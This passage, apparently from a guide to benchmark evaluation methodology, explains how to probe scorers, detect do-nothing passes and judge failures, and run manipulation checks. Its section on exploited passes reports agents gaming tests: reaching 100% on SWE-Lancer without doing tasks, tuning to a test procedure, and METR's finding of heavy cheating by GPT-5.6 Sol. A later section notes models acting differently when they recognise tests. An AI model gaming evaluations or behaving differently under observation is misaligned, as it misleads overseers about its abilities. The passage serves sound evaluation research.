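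## Testing the scorer with answers known to be wrong

A hand audit can find only the scoring mistakes that the models' responses happened to trigger. To look for others, an evaluator can write test responses, or probes, whose correct mark is beyond doubt and run the scorer on them. Probes need few resources because no model has to generate answers. It makes sense to run them before scoring any model, when a change to the scorer can't yet favour one model over another.

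### A basic set of probes

| Probe | Mark it should get | What a different mark shows |
|---|---|---|
| The reference answer | full marks | the scorer or test environment is broken |
| An empty submission | zero | the scorer gives credit for something other than the work |
| A fabricated but well-formed answer | zero | the scorer checks form and not content |
| A correct answer with a misleading report | full marks for content | the scorer relies on the model's description of its work |
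| A correct answer in an unusual form | full marks | the scorer is too strict and will produce false failures |
| An agent that does nothing | zero on every task | some tasks can't distinguish success from inaction |
| A script without a language model | well below the models | the tasks, as set up, don't need a language model |

The reference answer is a control. If it fails, the marks for the other probes mean little.

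A submission can be misleading even if it contains all 25 records a task asked for, for example if its summary gives the total as 40. If accurate reporting is part of the task, the submission should lose some points, and the evaluator should decide how many beforehand.

A script can get a high score even if the scorer has made no mistakes, because the script may have completed the tasks correctly. The scores are then accurate, but we can learn little about language models from the benchmark.

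Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) built similar probes into BenchAudit, an audit program described in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*. A scorer passes only if it scores the correct submission above every worse one by more than the smallest difference it can register, so a tie is a failure.

Empty and invented answers are easy to reject, so a scorer that passes these probes may still miss subtler errors. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) made harder probes by altering reference solutions. They left out one step or changed one value to an adjacent one to create near-misses that should fail, and added harmless steps, such as looking up a record without changing it, to create equivalent solutions that should pass.

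They tried this on 146 airline and banking tasks from τ²-bench, the customer-service benchmark that Im also used. The official scorer accepted every equivalent solution, and on 89 tasks it also rejected every wrong one. On another 33 tasks, it rejected an agent that did nothing, but it accepted at least one near-miss. It caught only 53% of the near-misses on these tasks on average, so an agent that skipped a required step would have passed about half the time.

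A deliberately damaged answer may still be correct. For Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the team cut reference scripts short or corrupted their output files. The official tests accepted 44 of the 133 results. Human reviewers found that 34 of those 44 still met every requirement of the task, in some cases because the deleted line had only printed a message, and that the other ten were false passes. Assuming that every damaged solution was wrong would have overstated the number of false passes more than fourfold.

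An evaluator using an LLM judge also has to repeat each probe, because the judge's verdict can change on the same input. MCP-Atlas uses one judge for all 500 of its tasks, and Zhang, Bai and colleagues found that it changed its verdict on 72 when it received the same input twice. It also failed to give full credit on 25 tasks to answers that repeated the reference claims word for word. The judge rejected a correct paraphrase of the reference answer on 47 tasks, so some of those rejections may have nothing to do with the paraphrase. Its instructions allow numbers to be off by up to 5%, yet it failed answers that were 4% off on 100 tasks and passed answers that were 6% off on 40.

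### ComtradeBench

Zhang, Motaali and colleagues used their probes on ComtradeBench, a benchmark they had released before suspecting a fault in it. An agent has to download trade records page by page from a simulated online service, retry failed requests, and remove duplicates and summary rows. It then submits the cleaned records with metadata, such as the number of rows, and a log of its actions.

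The team put three prepared submissions through the released scorer for a task with 2,345 records. All three came with a tidy log and a truthful row count. The last column compares the same submissions with the true records. It uses F1, which combines precision P, the share of submitted rows that are right, with recall R, the share of true rows that the agent submitted:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

| Submission | Original scorer | F1 against the true records |
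|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0.648 | 0.000 |
| Fabricated records | 0.987 | 0.000 |
| Correct records | 0.987 | 1.000 |

The scorer awards up to 100 points across six categories. The empty submission earned 18 of 30 points for correctness, all 30 for completeness and robustness combined, and another 16.8 for efficiency, data quality and the log. A safeguard halved two of the other marks because the correctness mark was low, but the submission still received almost two-thirds of the points.

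On a smaller task with 25 records, the team paired correct data with a report that contradicted it. This lowered the score by 0.398, from 0.980 to about 0.58. An empty submission with a tidy report scored higher on the same task, at 0.645.

The published leaderboard had already suggested a problem. Kimi and Claude, two leading models from different companies, both averaged 97.5 out of 100, while a fixed-rule script that uses no language model averaged 96.8. GPT-5 averaged 93.2 and Llama-3.3-70B 89.3 over the ten tasks, both below the script. The scores were nearly identical on every task except one, in which the simulated service becomes more difficult as the agent succeeds.

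### Two faults that hide each other

The tied scores had two causes. One was the scaffold, the code around a model that calls tools, repeats steps and does other work to carry out the task. ComtradeBench's original scaffold retried failed requests, fetched every page, removed duplicates and summary rows, and submitted the result. The benchmark was meant to test those decisions, but the model only filled in a few blanks, such as which query to run.

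The other cause was the scorer, which graded the form of a submission and never compared its values with the true ones. For correctness, it compared the number of submitted rows with the number stated in the submission's own metadata. For robustness, it gave credit for a log entry about a repeated request, whether or not the agent had recovered the data.

Zhang, Motaali and colleagues tested whether fixing one fault would be enough. They ran seven models on the task with duplicates, five times each, under the original scaffold and under a reduced one that left every decision to the model. They scored each submission twice, once with the original scorer and once against the true records.

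| Scaffold | Model | Original scorer | F1 against the true records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | each of the seven | 0.987 | 1.000 |
| Reduced | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.948 | 1.000 |
| Reduced | Claude Fable 5 | 0.902 | 1.000 |
| Reduced | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.781 | 1.000 |
| Reduced | GPT-5 | 0.768 | 1.000 |
| Reduced | GPT-4o | 0.614 | 0.400 |
| Reduced | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.523 | 0.000 |
| Reduced | GPT-4o mini | 0.000 | 0.000 |

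Under the original scaffold, all seven models submitted identical files, so no scorer could have distinguished between the models. Checking those files against the true records gives every model a perfect score, which is accurate but measures the scaffold rather than the models.

Changing only the scaffold separates the models, but the original scorer then scores them inaccurately. Four models returned perfect data in every run, yet their scores ranged from 0.768 to 0.948. Llama-3.3-70B returned no correct records and still scored 0.523. From these scores alone, an evaluator could reasonably conclude that Claude Sonnet 4.6 was much better than GPT-5 at the task, although both had done it perfectly.

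This experiment covers one task and five runs per model, and four models still tie after both repairs. In a larger test of eight models on five tasks, with ten runs per task, the average F1 ranged from 0.974 for Claude Fable 5 to 0.000 for Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-7B.

Those zeros don't show that the two models made bad decisions about duplicates or failed requests, because the reduced scaffold also required them to write out every cleaned record in their submissions. When the scaffold wrote out the records, Llama-3.3-70B retrieved about 83% of them, but on its own it submitted an empty file. On a task with 750 records, this requirement made a good score impossible for most models. Each record takes about 54 tokens, and most models had a budget of 6,000 tokens, enough for 111 records. Even if all 111 were right, recall would be 111 / 750 = 0.148 and F1 would be 0.26. The team left this task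 out of its averages.

Handing every decision to the model is also unnecessary if the evaluator wants to know how well a complete product works. A company that plans to use the original scaffold can keep it, replace the scorer, and report the result as the performance of the whole system. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues accept this as an alternative repair. It would be wrong only to present that score as a measure of the model. (On other benchmarks, too, a different scaffold can change the score of the same model.)

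A scorer that grades form can also produce false research findings. Before finding the scorer's flaw, the team had registered a prediction that agents would do worse when faults became steadily more frequent than when they stayed constant at the same average rate. GPT-5's results under the original scorer supported the prediction, with a statistically significant difference of 0.011 (p = 0.034). But when the team checked the same runs against the true records, the submitted data was equally correct under both conditions.

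### How common such scorers are

The team classified the scorers of nine benchmarks, including ComtradeBench, to see whether others had the same fault. Six scorers mainly check the outcome, such as the final answer or the state of a database. BFCL's scorer compares function calls with a specification, ToolBench uses an LLM judge, and only ComtradeBench's scorer grades form alone.

The evidence behind this count is uneven, because the team ran probes on four of the scorers and classified the other five by reading their code. For BFCL, it put five prepared submissions through the scorer for each of 400 questions and got the expected mark all 2,000 times. For GAIA, a test for general assistants, it used only five types of answer. The scorer passed all five correct answers, with and without changes to spacing, capital letters or unit signs, and failed all five invented ones.

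One in nine is also not an estimate of how many benchmarks have unreliable scorers. The team concluded from ToolBench's code that its judge could score an invented answer as high as a correct one, because the judge has no reference answer to compare with. A scorer that rejects invented answers may still make many other errors, as Vaghasiya and colleagues' audit of BFCL v4 showed.

More demanding tests reveal more faults in scorers. Zhang, Bai and colleagues consider the hand-written checks in DeepSWE, a programming benchmark, the strongest of the scorers they examined. But on 36 of its 106 tasks, they could delete a block of changed lines from the reference solution and still get full marks. On Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional tasks, they confirmed at least one scoring error on 27 of 82 tasks. One scorer gave full marks to a file that assigned every transaction to an "unknown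 customer", because it compared only five totals.

Probes can also go out of date. In one typesetting task in *Terminal-Bench* 2.0, the scorer accepted wrong outputs because a faulty build left it without the correct answer for comparison. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) reports that the task's average pass rate fell from 53.3% to 36.7% after the repair. A scorer that passed its probes on the developer's computer can fail this way on another, so evaluators should rerun the probes whenever they rebuild the environment.

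### Agents that do nothing

On some tasks, the right response is to change nothing. In the airline tasks of τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, some customers ask for changes that their tickets don't allow, and the scorer passes the agent if the database is unchanged at the end. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that an agent that returns empty responses therefore passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail ones. An agent based on GPT-4o had scored 35% on the airline tasks.

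Several stronger models also scored below the do-nothing agent's 38%. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports results for 14 models on 50 airline tasks, and at least seven scored lower than the do-nothing agent, including GPT-5 at 30% and DeepSeek R1 at 10%. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 54%.

These low scores still contain some information. The do-nothing agent passed 19 of the 50 tasks and GPT-5 passed 15, so GPT-5 must have failed at least four of the tasks that only required leaving the database unchanged. It presumably made changes that the airline's policy forbids, which are real mistakes unless the answer key was wrong.

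High scores are harder to interpret. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 27 tasks, but an agent that did nothing would pass 19. Depending on how many of those 19 were among the 27, the model solved between 8 and 27 of the 31 tasks that required action. Evaluators can remove this ambiguity by reporting the two groups separately.

Later versions of the benchmark fixed some of its faults. *τ²-Bench* (2025) describes separate checks for the database, the information the agent gives the customer, and the actions it takes. Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, has released many corrections to the original tasks. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Benchmark* page describes a cleaned airline set that keeps 26 of the 50 tasks and leaves out those with problems such as wrong answer keys or unclear instructions.

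Agents can still pass some tasks by doing nothing, however. Zhang, Bai and colleagues found 24 airline tasks in τ²-bench for which the reference solution makes no change to the database. On 23 of them, the scorer doesn't require the agent to tell the customer anything either, so an agent that does nothing gets full marks. The obvious fix is to require the agent to explain why the request is impossible, but someone would then have to check that the scorer recognises a good explanation.

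Tasks that require the agent to produce something are easier to protect. An agent that did nothing failed all 72 testable tasks from Terminal-Bench and its scientific counterpart, TB-Science. But the harness still has to check what the agent submitted. In a case from *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026), an agent asked to summarise a chapter read the file and stopped without writing anything. The harness marked the submission as invalid, then gave it a perfect score. The validity check has to run before the scorer and be able to block it.

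### Content-free answers and LLM judges

LLM judges can also give credit to answers with no content. An early demonstration, *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024), tested a "null model" that gave the same irrelevant response to every question. The null model had a length-corrected win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge chooses between two models' answers. It also scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench.

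The null model's response was designed to win, so the result shows how badly those judges could fail but doesn't measure how often they failed in normal use. The judges are also several generations old.

Scorers can also pass simpler wrong answers. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested ten short strings, including single punctuation marks and words that carry no answer. GPT-4o wrongly passed up to 35% of responses that consisted only of punctuation. Judges trained specifically for marking did better but still accepted some of these strings.

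This matters even if nobody is trying to cheat, because models sometimes return an almost empty response. If a model does this on 20% of questions and the judge passes 35% of those responses, the model's score is inflated by 0.20 × 0.35 = 0.07, or 7 percentage points. A harness can prevent this by rejecting such responses before they reach the judge, at least where an answer must have a recognisable form.

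The study also presents newly trained judges, called Master-RMs, which accepted almost none of the ten strings. This is a useful improvement, but it doesn't show how those judges would handle other strings. An evaluator can test any judge by sending it an empty response, a punctuation mark, a sentence that only announces an answer, and a fluent answer to a different question. The evaluator should try each of these with many questions, because a judge may reject a colon on one question and accept it on another.

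Some questions in WebArena, a test of agents that use websites, have no answer, and the right response is to say so. Zhu and colleagues found that the judge marked empty replies to these questions as correct. This fault and errors in text matching together raised agents' scores by 1.4 to 5.2 percentage points.

### Passes won by exploiting the test

A capable agent can find a fault in a test and use it to pass without doing the task. The risk is greatest when the agent can access the answers or the scoring code. Zhu and colleagues showed that an agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid programming jobs, without completing any of them, because the test environment didn't protect the tests. Before running an agent, evaluators should therefore check what it can read and change.

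It isn't always clear whether a pass counts as an exploit. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* describes an agent that had to write a strong program for a competition between programs. The agent noticed that the test always ran opponents the same way and tuned its program to that procedure. The program won, and the procedure wasn't hidden, but the result is weak evidence of how the program would do in a different competition. Task instructions should state which strategies are off limits, because otherwise the evaluator has to decide after seeing the result.

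An evaluator who finds exploited passes can score them in three ways. For example, an agent might pass 50 of 100 tasks legitimately, pass 20 by exploiting the test, and fail 30. Its score is 50% if the exploited passes count as failures, 70% if they count as successes, and 62.5% (50 / 80) if the evaluator discards them.

The choice can matter much more for other measures. In June, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published an assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that estimates the model's time horizon. This is the length of software task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR counts it as cheating when a model improves its result by exploiting faults in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. It detected more cheating from GPT-5.6 Sol than from any other public model it had tested with the same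 type of scaffold.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same runs. Time horizons are this sensitive because a few long tasks largely determine where a strong model's success rate falls to half. If the model's passes on those tasks are doubtful, so is most of the evidence about the upper end of its ability.

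METR's standard rule is to count cheating as failure. One argument for the rule is that a model that cheats hasn't done the task within the rules, and someone who had asked for the work would not have received it. The rule also gives developers no reason to tolerate exploits. But a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly, so the estimate can understate its ability. That is a serious drawback if the evaluator wants to know whether a model could be dangerous.

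A model that exploits a fault to finish a 100-hour task in a few minutes hasn't shown that it can do 100 hours of work, because a task's length is the time a person needs to do the work, not to find a way around it. Counting such cheating as success can still be defended, since finding the fault took skill and the test accepted the result. If the instructions were vague, the model may not even have broken a rule.

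Discarding the attempts avoids both assumptions and seems fair, because an exploited task gives no direct evidence of whether the model could have solved it. But as with unreadable answers, this works only if the remaining tasks are a fair sample. For GPT-5.6 Sol, discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the confidence interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

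METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. Besides the missing data, the result depends heavily on which cheating attempts the evaluators detect. An exploit that nobody notices counts as a success under every rule, so even the lowest estimate could be too high. An estimate of over 270 hours is also far beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable. METR believes that the scaffold prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats, so a different setup might have produced fewer disputed passes.

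The choice of rule also changes how the model compares with others. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, an estimate of 11.3 hours puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. An estimate of over 270 hours would put it far ahead of both. METR concluded that the model was probably not much more capable than the best existing ones, but it based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication, though METR says this review was meant to protect confidential information and did not change its conclusions.

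For most benchmarks, counting detected exploits as failures is a sensible rule for the headline score, provided the evaluator also publishes the number of exploits and the scores under the other two rules. If the three scores lead to different conclusions, it is better to repair the fault and run the affected tasks again. The new runs show whether the model can do the work without that shortcut, which the old runs can't show under any of the three rules.

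## Checking that a change of test conditions took effect

Once the answers are readable and the scorer marks them correctly, an evaluator can change the test conditions, for example by relabelling the answer options from letters to numbers, to see whether the score stays the same. An unchanged score means little until a manipulation check shows that the change took effect.

### Manipulation checks in psychology

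Psychologists have dealt with this problem for decades, because they often try to change something they can't observe directly. For example, a video meant to make participants anxious may bore some of them. *How do manipulation checks interfere with the inference of causal relationships?* (2024), which uses J. Merrill Carlsmith and colleagues' definition of a manipulation check, separates two questions. The first is whether the video made people more anxious, which a researcher can check by comparing the anxiety of people who saw it with that of people who didn't. The second is whether it changed only anxiety, which requires measuring other states too, such as boredom.

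*The Effects of Social Distance and Front-of-Package Claims on Healthy Food Selection* reports a typical manipulation check. Participants imagined shopping either for their children or for themselves, then rated how much they had thought of each. Ratings for thoughts of children averaged 6.37 in the first group and 4.60 in the second. The scenario clearly worked, though participants shopping for themselves also thought of their children to some degree.

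Other checks test whether participants took in the facts. In *Revisiting the Motivated Denial of Mind to Animals Used for Food*, participants read about an animal and later had to identify its fate from three options. Nine people failed at least one such question.

The main objection is that a check can change behaviour. *Are Manipulation Checks Necessary?* (Hauser, Ellsworth and Gonzalez, 2018) points out that a check can amplify, undo or interact with the effect of a treatment. For example, a question about anxiety may make people notice their anxiety and try to control it. Experimenters usually ask the question at the same point for everyone, so they can't tell whether it had such an effect. The animal study defends factual checks by arguing that they make participants more attentive without weakening the effect, but greater attention is also a change in behaviour.

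Another objection is that dropping people who fail the check from one group can make the groups differ, even though random assignment made them alike on average. If the video fails mostly on calm people, dropping them leaves a video group that was more anxious to begin with.

### Which objections apply to language models

A check question inside a test becomes part of the model's input and can affect every later answer. But an evaluator can copy the conversation after the model has answered and ask the question only in the copy. The original answer already exists, so the question can't alter it. This isn't possible with a person. (If an agent keeps notes between sessions, the evaluator also has to give the copy its own notes.)

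Excluding questions that fail the check can bias results for models too. Suppose an evaluator adds a sentence of social pressure to 200 questions, and the sentence has no effect on the answers. With or without it, the model gets 90% of the 140 short questions right and 50% of the 60 long ones, or 78% overall. A check shows that the model overlooks the sentence in the long questions. If the evaluator drops those 60 from the changed version only, the score on that version rises to 90%, and social pressure appears to have improved accuracy by 12 points.

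As with unreadable answers, the evaluator can instead compare scores on only the questions that remain in both versions. The model scores 90% on these in each version. This comparison is possible because one model can answer every question under both conditions, whereas many experiments show each participant only one condition. The result applies only to the short questions, so the evaluator should also report the comparison on all 200.

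For a benchmark, it helps to split the check into three questions, because each needs a different test.

| Question | Test | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Did the change reach the scored input? | compare the exact prompts | new option labels never enter the prompt |
| Did the model register it? | ask a factual question in a separate run, or look for a behaviour that should change | a safety instruction doesn't increase protective speech |
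| Does it represent the intended concept? | try other wordings and a neutral control | a sentence about colleagues works only because it mentions option B |

### Comparing the prompts

Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, looked for faults in their own tests of five safety benchmarks. They ran two open-weight models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, on 200 questions from each benchmark. They then changed the questions' format, their wording, and the content the benchmark is about, for example by making a toxic text harmless.

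One of the format changes relabels the answer options. The code stored the new label style with each question, but the code that assembles the prompt didn't read it, so the prompt kept the old labels. After Li and colleagues fixed this, only 0.2% of format changes left the prompt identical to the original on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, and 1.8% on BBQ, a test of social bias.

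But the harness built the scored prompts with a second prompt builder, in another file, that still did not apply the new style. The silent no-op rate for those prompts was 100% on both benchmarks. The paper's main text reports this rate for label changes, while its table of rates reports it for format changes in general. Either way, none of the scored prompts contained the new labels.

The reassuring figures of 0.2% and 1.8% were correct, but they described prompts the scorer didn't use. An evaluator should compare the logged requests that produced the scores, not prompts that another function rebuilds later. For each question, a short script can compare the original request with the changed one character by character. The share of identical pairs is the silent no-op rate. The comparison has to include the system prompt and the generation settings, because some changes, such as a new temperature,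 don't alter the prompt text.

Silent no-ops also occur when a text contains nothing for a rule to change. One of the team's rules for restructuring sentences left between 57% and 93% of questions unchanged because it looked for particular phrases that most of them didn't contain. A rule that puts text into capitals does nothing to text already in capitals.

On CrowS-Pairs, five of the six format and wording changes had no effect on the scored text because they edited a separate question field. The benchmark tests whether a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotypical sentence than to a similar one about another group, and the scorer uses only those two sentences. The effective no-op rate, which is the share of cases where a change left the scored text the same, was 83%, although a check on the older prompt builder had given 11%.

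Comparing prompts can also reveal unintended changes. On ToxiGen, where the model has to decide whether a text is toxic, one format change put an extra instruction in front of the text, so the model could treat the instruction as part of what it had to judge. Li and colleagues list this as a known fault that they did not fix.

All these faults come from one team's code, so they don't show how common silent no-ops are elsewhere.

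### Differences of exactly zero

Even if every prompt has changed, a fault in the scorer can prevent the change from affecting the score. Li and colleagues introduced such a fault while repairing the silent no-ops.

The new ToxiGen scorer compared the log-probabilities of two tokens, one for "toxic" and one for "non-toxic", but it requested only the 50 most probable tokens. On most questions, neither answer was among them. The code then gave both a log-probability of minus infinity and broke the tie by choosing the more common class. Changes in format and wording could no longer affect the answer, so the score differences were exactly zero. Comparing the prompts would not have exposed this, because they did differ.

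The faulty result would have looked excellent. Li and colleagues summarise each test with a ratio that should be high if a model responds to content and ignores presentation:

ratio = content difference / max(format difference, wording difference, 0.01)

Each difference is the average absolute change in a question's score. The 0.01 prevents division by zero. On ToxiGen, the content changes still produced a difference of 0.2, but only because they changed the correct answers. The ratio would therefore have been 0.2 / 0.01 = 20, even though the scorer was giving the same default answer to most questions.

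The team noticed the fault only when it inspected the stored log-probabilities. It then requested the two tokens directly and wrote a test that fails if the fault returns. With the repaired scorer, Qwen's differences were 0.058 for format, 0.087 for wording and 0.708 for content, so the content difference was about 8 times the wording difference.

A score difference of exactly zero is a warning sign that the change did not take effect, because real changes usually alter at least a few marks. After the repairs, format changes produced differences of 0.012 to 0.140 across all ten combinations of model and benchmark. Evaluators should also count the changed marks, because gains and losses can cancel out in the totals.

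A difference of exactly zero is sometimes real. On TruthfulQA, changing the wording had no effect on Qwen's scores but made a difference of 0.105 for Mistral. The same code builds the prompts for both models, so at least some of the changes presumably reached Qwen too. On CrowS-Pairs, the difference was zero for both models, as one would expect if the changes never reached the scorer. Running a second model is therefore an easy control, though it can't replace comparing the prompts.

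A difference of exactly one is also suspicious. On TruthfulQA, the content changes reversed every mark for both models, so all of the roughly 100 questions each model had got wrong were now marked right. If the models had changed their answers, some answers would probably have moved from one wrong option to another. The simplest explanation is that the models kept their answers and only the answer key changed, but the published figures can't confirm this.

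### Checking that the model registered the change

A change to the prompt may have no influence on the model, for example because it is buried in a long document. To check whether the model can retrieve the changed information, an evaluator can ask about it in a separate copy of the conversation. If the prompt says that three colleagues chose B, the evaluator can ask which option they chose. A correct answer doesn't show that the information influenced the model's original answer, and the question itself draws attention to it.

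Asking a model whether it felt pressured is less useful. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027), a review of psychological research on language models, cites evidence that models can agree both that they are extroverts and that they are introverts. Self-reports from a model that contradicts itself in this way aren't a reliable check on its internal state.

The alternative is a behavioural marker, something the model should do more or less often if the change took effect. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people discuss everyday problems with GPT-4o. In some conditions, the model had a hidden aim, such as making the user more dependent on it. Human annotators read a sample of the conversations to confirm that the model had followed its assigned condition.

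A marker that works for one model may fail for another. In *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, Fukui (2026) simulated groups of ten agents in a residential facility under increasingly coercive demands. In some groups, every agent received a prefix of about 200 tokens telling it to refuse harmful requests and protect vulnerable people. The marker was the amount of protective speech, which a program counted using keyword lists. The check passed if groups with the prefix produced more than 1.2 times as much protective speech as groups without it.

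| Model | Japanese | English |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, earlier studies | 1.63 | 2.41 |
| GPT-4o mini, later study | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B, later study | 0.99 | 1.17 |

The prefix had worked well on Llama, but it failed the check in all four cells of the later study. In Japanese, GPT-4o mini produced less protective speech with the prefix than without it. Both newer models had passed the same check in a pilot with only three runs per condition. Fukui had replaced another Qwen model that failed the pilot. Selecting models on so few runs favours those that passed by luck, so the ratios were likely to fall somewhat in the later study. Fukui attributes the failure to differences between the models, but the later study also used a lower temperature (0.7 instead of 0.9).

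Fukui kept all 80 simulations and treated the failed check as a finding, arguing that the models respond to the prefix in different ways. Keeping the data was sensible, since excluding the failed cells would have left nothing to report. The interpretation is weaker because, as Fukui acknowledges, the prefix may not have influenced the two models at all. Fukui describes the resulting account of each model's behavior as a source of hypotheses.

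There is some evidence that the prefix affected GPT-4o mini in English. The study's main outcome is an index that rises with private monologue and sexual content and falls with protective speech. The index fell significantly when the agents received the prefix (p = 0.012), although the amount of protective speech stayed the same. The marker may have been too narrow to detect what the prefix changed.

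Keyword counts can also be wrong. For another measure, Fukui's program counted GPT-4o mini's frequent use of "minasan", Japanese for "everyone", as references to individuals because the word ends in the honorific "san". Correcting this changed the ratio of group references to individual ones from 1.4 to 1,555. Before using a marker, an evaluator should have people check a sample of what it counts, as with a scorer.

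### Choices that no model makes

A change can also fail to affect the score because it works only through a choice that the model never makes. This happened in one version of the ComtradeBench experiment by Zhang, Motaali and colleagues on increasing and constant faults. The scaffold handled the routine work and left the model to decide only whether to retry or skip a request after a fault. Three models each completed 20 episodes under each condition, 120 in total, and never chose to skip.

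The average difference between the two conditions was 0.000. The models could affect their scores only by skipping, so this result gives no information about how they cope with increasing faults. Running more episodes would not have helped. The team calculates that the experiment had a 99.8% chance of detecting a large effect, but this calculation assumes that the effect can change the score.

A choice is informative only if models sometimes choose differently and different choices lead to different scores. Evaluators can check whether choices affect scores before running any model, by using scripts that always retry, always skip, or decide based on how many requests remain. If all the scripts get the same score, the choice doesn't matter. Checking whether models vary their choices requires a pilot with real models.

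### Why an unchanged score is not enough

If a change takes effect on only some of the questions and the other scores stay the same, then

observed change = share of questions affected × average change on those questions

A claim of robustness is a claim that the last term, the average effect on the altered questions, is small. The observed change in accuracy can also be small because few questions were altered. Li and colleagues' sentence rule, for example, left between 57% and 93% of the questions unchanged. If accuracy fell by two points overall under such a rule, the average fall on the altered questions would be 2 / 0.43 = 4.7 points with 57% unchanged and 2 / 0.07 = 28.6 points with 93% unchanged. If no question were altered, the observed change would be zero whatever the size of the effect.

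Both the score and the check therefore matter:

| | Score stays the same | Score changes |
|---|---|---|
| **Check passed** | evidence of robustness, as far as the test is precise enough | evidence that the change matters |
| **Check failed** | no conclusion | something had an effect, but perhaps not the intended change |

Fukui's Japanese results belong in the lower left cell. With Llama, the safety prefix made the main index worse in Japanese, which Fukui calls alignment backfire. With GPT-4o mini and Qwen, the index showed no significant change (p = 0.269 and 0.745), and Fukui concludes that the backfire is specific to Llama. But the prefix had failed its check in both of these models. The backfire may not occur in them, or the prefix may have influenced them too little to cause it. Deciding between these explanations would require a stronger prefix that passes the check.

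A failed check doesn't prove that the change of conditions had no effect, as GPT-4o mini's English results suggest. If the score changes despite a failed check, the evaluator should look for a better marker and for unintended differences between the conditions.

### Wording and concept

If an evaluator adds "Three colleagues have already chosen B" to a prompt and the model chooses B more often, it may be responding to social pressure or only to the mention of B just before it answers. A control sentence such as "Option B is the second in the list" also mentions B but applies no pressure. If the control has the same effect, the mention of B explains the result. The evaluator should also express the pressure in several different ways, because a model that responds to social pressure should do so however it is worded.

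Even trivial changes in wording can have large effects. Lin describes research in which GPT models judged moral dilemmas and seemed to have human-like preferences, such as saving more lives. Many of these preferences reversed when other researchers changed the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", which have no moral content. If researchers change the moral content of a dilemma and the model's choice changes, they therefore have to compare that effect with the effect of changing only the labels.

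A neutral control would also have helped in Fukui's study, which compared agents given the safety prefix with agents given no prefix. The prefix added about 200 tokens as well as safety instructions. Fukui states in one place that the prefix was in English in every condition and in another that it was translated. If it was in English, the Japanese agents received a change of language along with the instructions. A neutral prefix of the same length and in the same language would separate the effect of the instructions from the effects of added length and language.

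Li and colleagues compared real changes with placebo changes in eight combinations of model and benchmark. In four of them, their ratio was at least four times as high for the real changes as for the placebos. In the other four, the difference was smaller or went the other way, so the evidence that the models were responding to the intended content is mixed.

For agents, a script without a language model can serve as a control. After the test in which no model skipped a request, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues limited the number of requests and reduced the limit partway through, in a way that affected only the episodes with increasing faults. The models then skipped requests in 38 of 120 episodes, and all three scored lower when faults increased. Under the same conditions, the score of a script that always retried fell by 0.096, more than any model's. The scores fell because the agents ran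 out of requests, not because growing stress harmed the models' decisions, which reduced the loss.

### When a model recognises the test

Some tests are valid only if the model responds as it would to a real user. A model that recognises the test may behave differently, for instance by being more careful. Its score then won't describe its behaviour in ordinary use, even if the prompt is exactly as the evaluator intended. Lin describes a related problem with psychological questionnaires, which often appear in training data. The model may recognise the items and reproduce familiar answers, which reveal little about the trait the questionnaire is supposed to measure.

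An evaluator can show a separate copy of the model some test conversations and some real ones, and ask which are tests. The real conversations are needed because a model that labels 80% of the tests as tests has recognised very little if it also gives that label to 75% of the real conversations. If it gives that label to only 10% of the real ones, it can distinguish the two well. Like any direct question, this measures what the model can recognise when asked, which may be more than it recognises unprompted.

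A model's ability to recognise tests matters most when it could change its behaviour in response, as in tests of honesty or of willingness to help with harmful requests. It matters less for arithmetic, where the model still has to find the answer. If a model can identify the tests, the evaluator can rewrite them to resemble real conversations more closely and compare the model's behaviour on the two versions. The evaluator also needs to check that the rewritten tests are harder to recognise.

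## Measuring how far the score moves with the test conditions

Once a manipulation check has passed, the evaluator can measure how far the score moves. Subtracting one percentage from another isn't enough, because many answers can change without moving the score much, and a test with too few questions can fail to detect even a large effect.

### Choosing the conditions in advance

Evaluators should commit to a list of test conditions before they see any scores. Someone who tries ten prompts and then picks which ones to report can make almost any model look stable or unstable.

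| Condition | A way to vary it | What stays the same | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | rewrite the instructions or the question | facts, numbers and answer | re-generate |
| Option order | move the correct answer to each position in turn | the text of the options | re-generate |
| Response format | remove the options and ask for a written answer | the question, which has to make sense without them | re-generate |
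| Scorer | apply another extractor or judge | the stored outputs | re-score |
| Scaffold | run the model inside a different agent program | tasks, tools and budget | re-generate |

The list of test conditions should contain only those that a competent evaluator might have chosen. It should exclude, for example, the RedSage-Bench settings that left Qwen3.6 with empty outputs, because they were a fault to fix before this stage.

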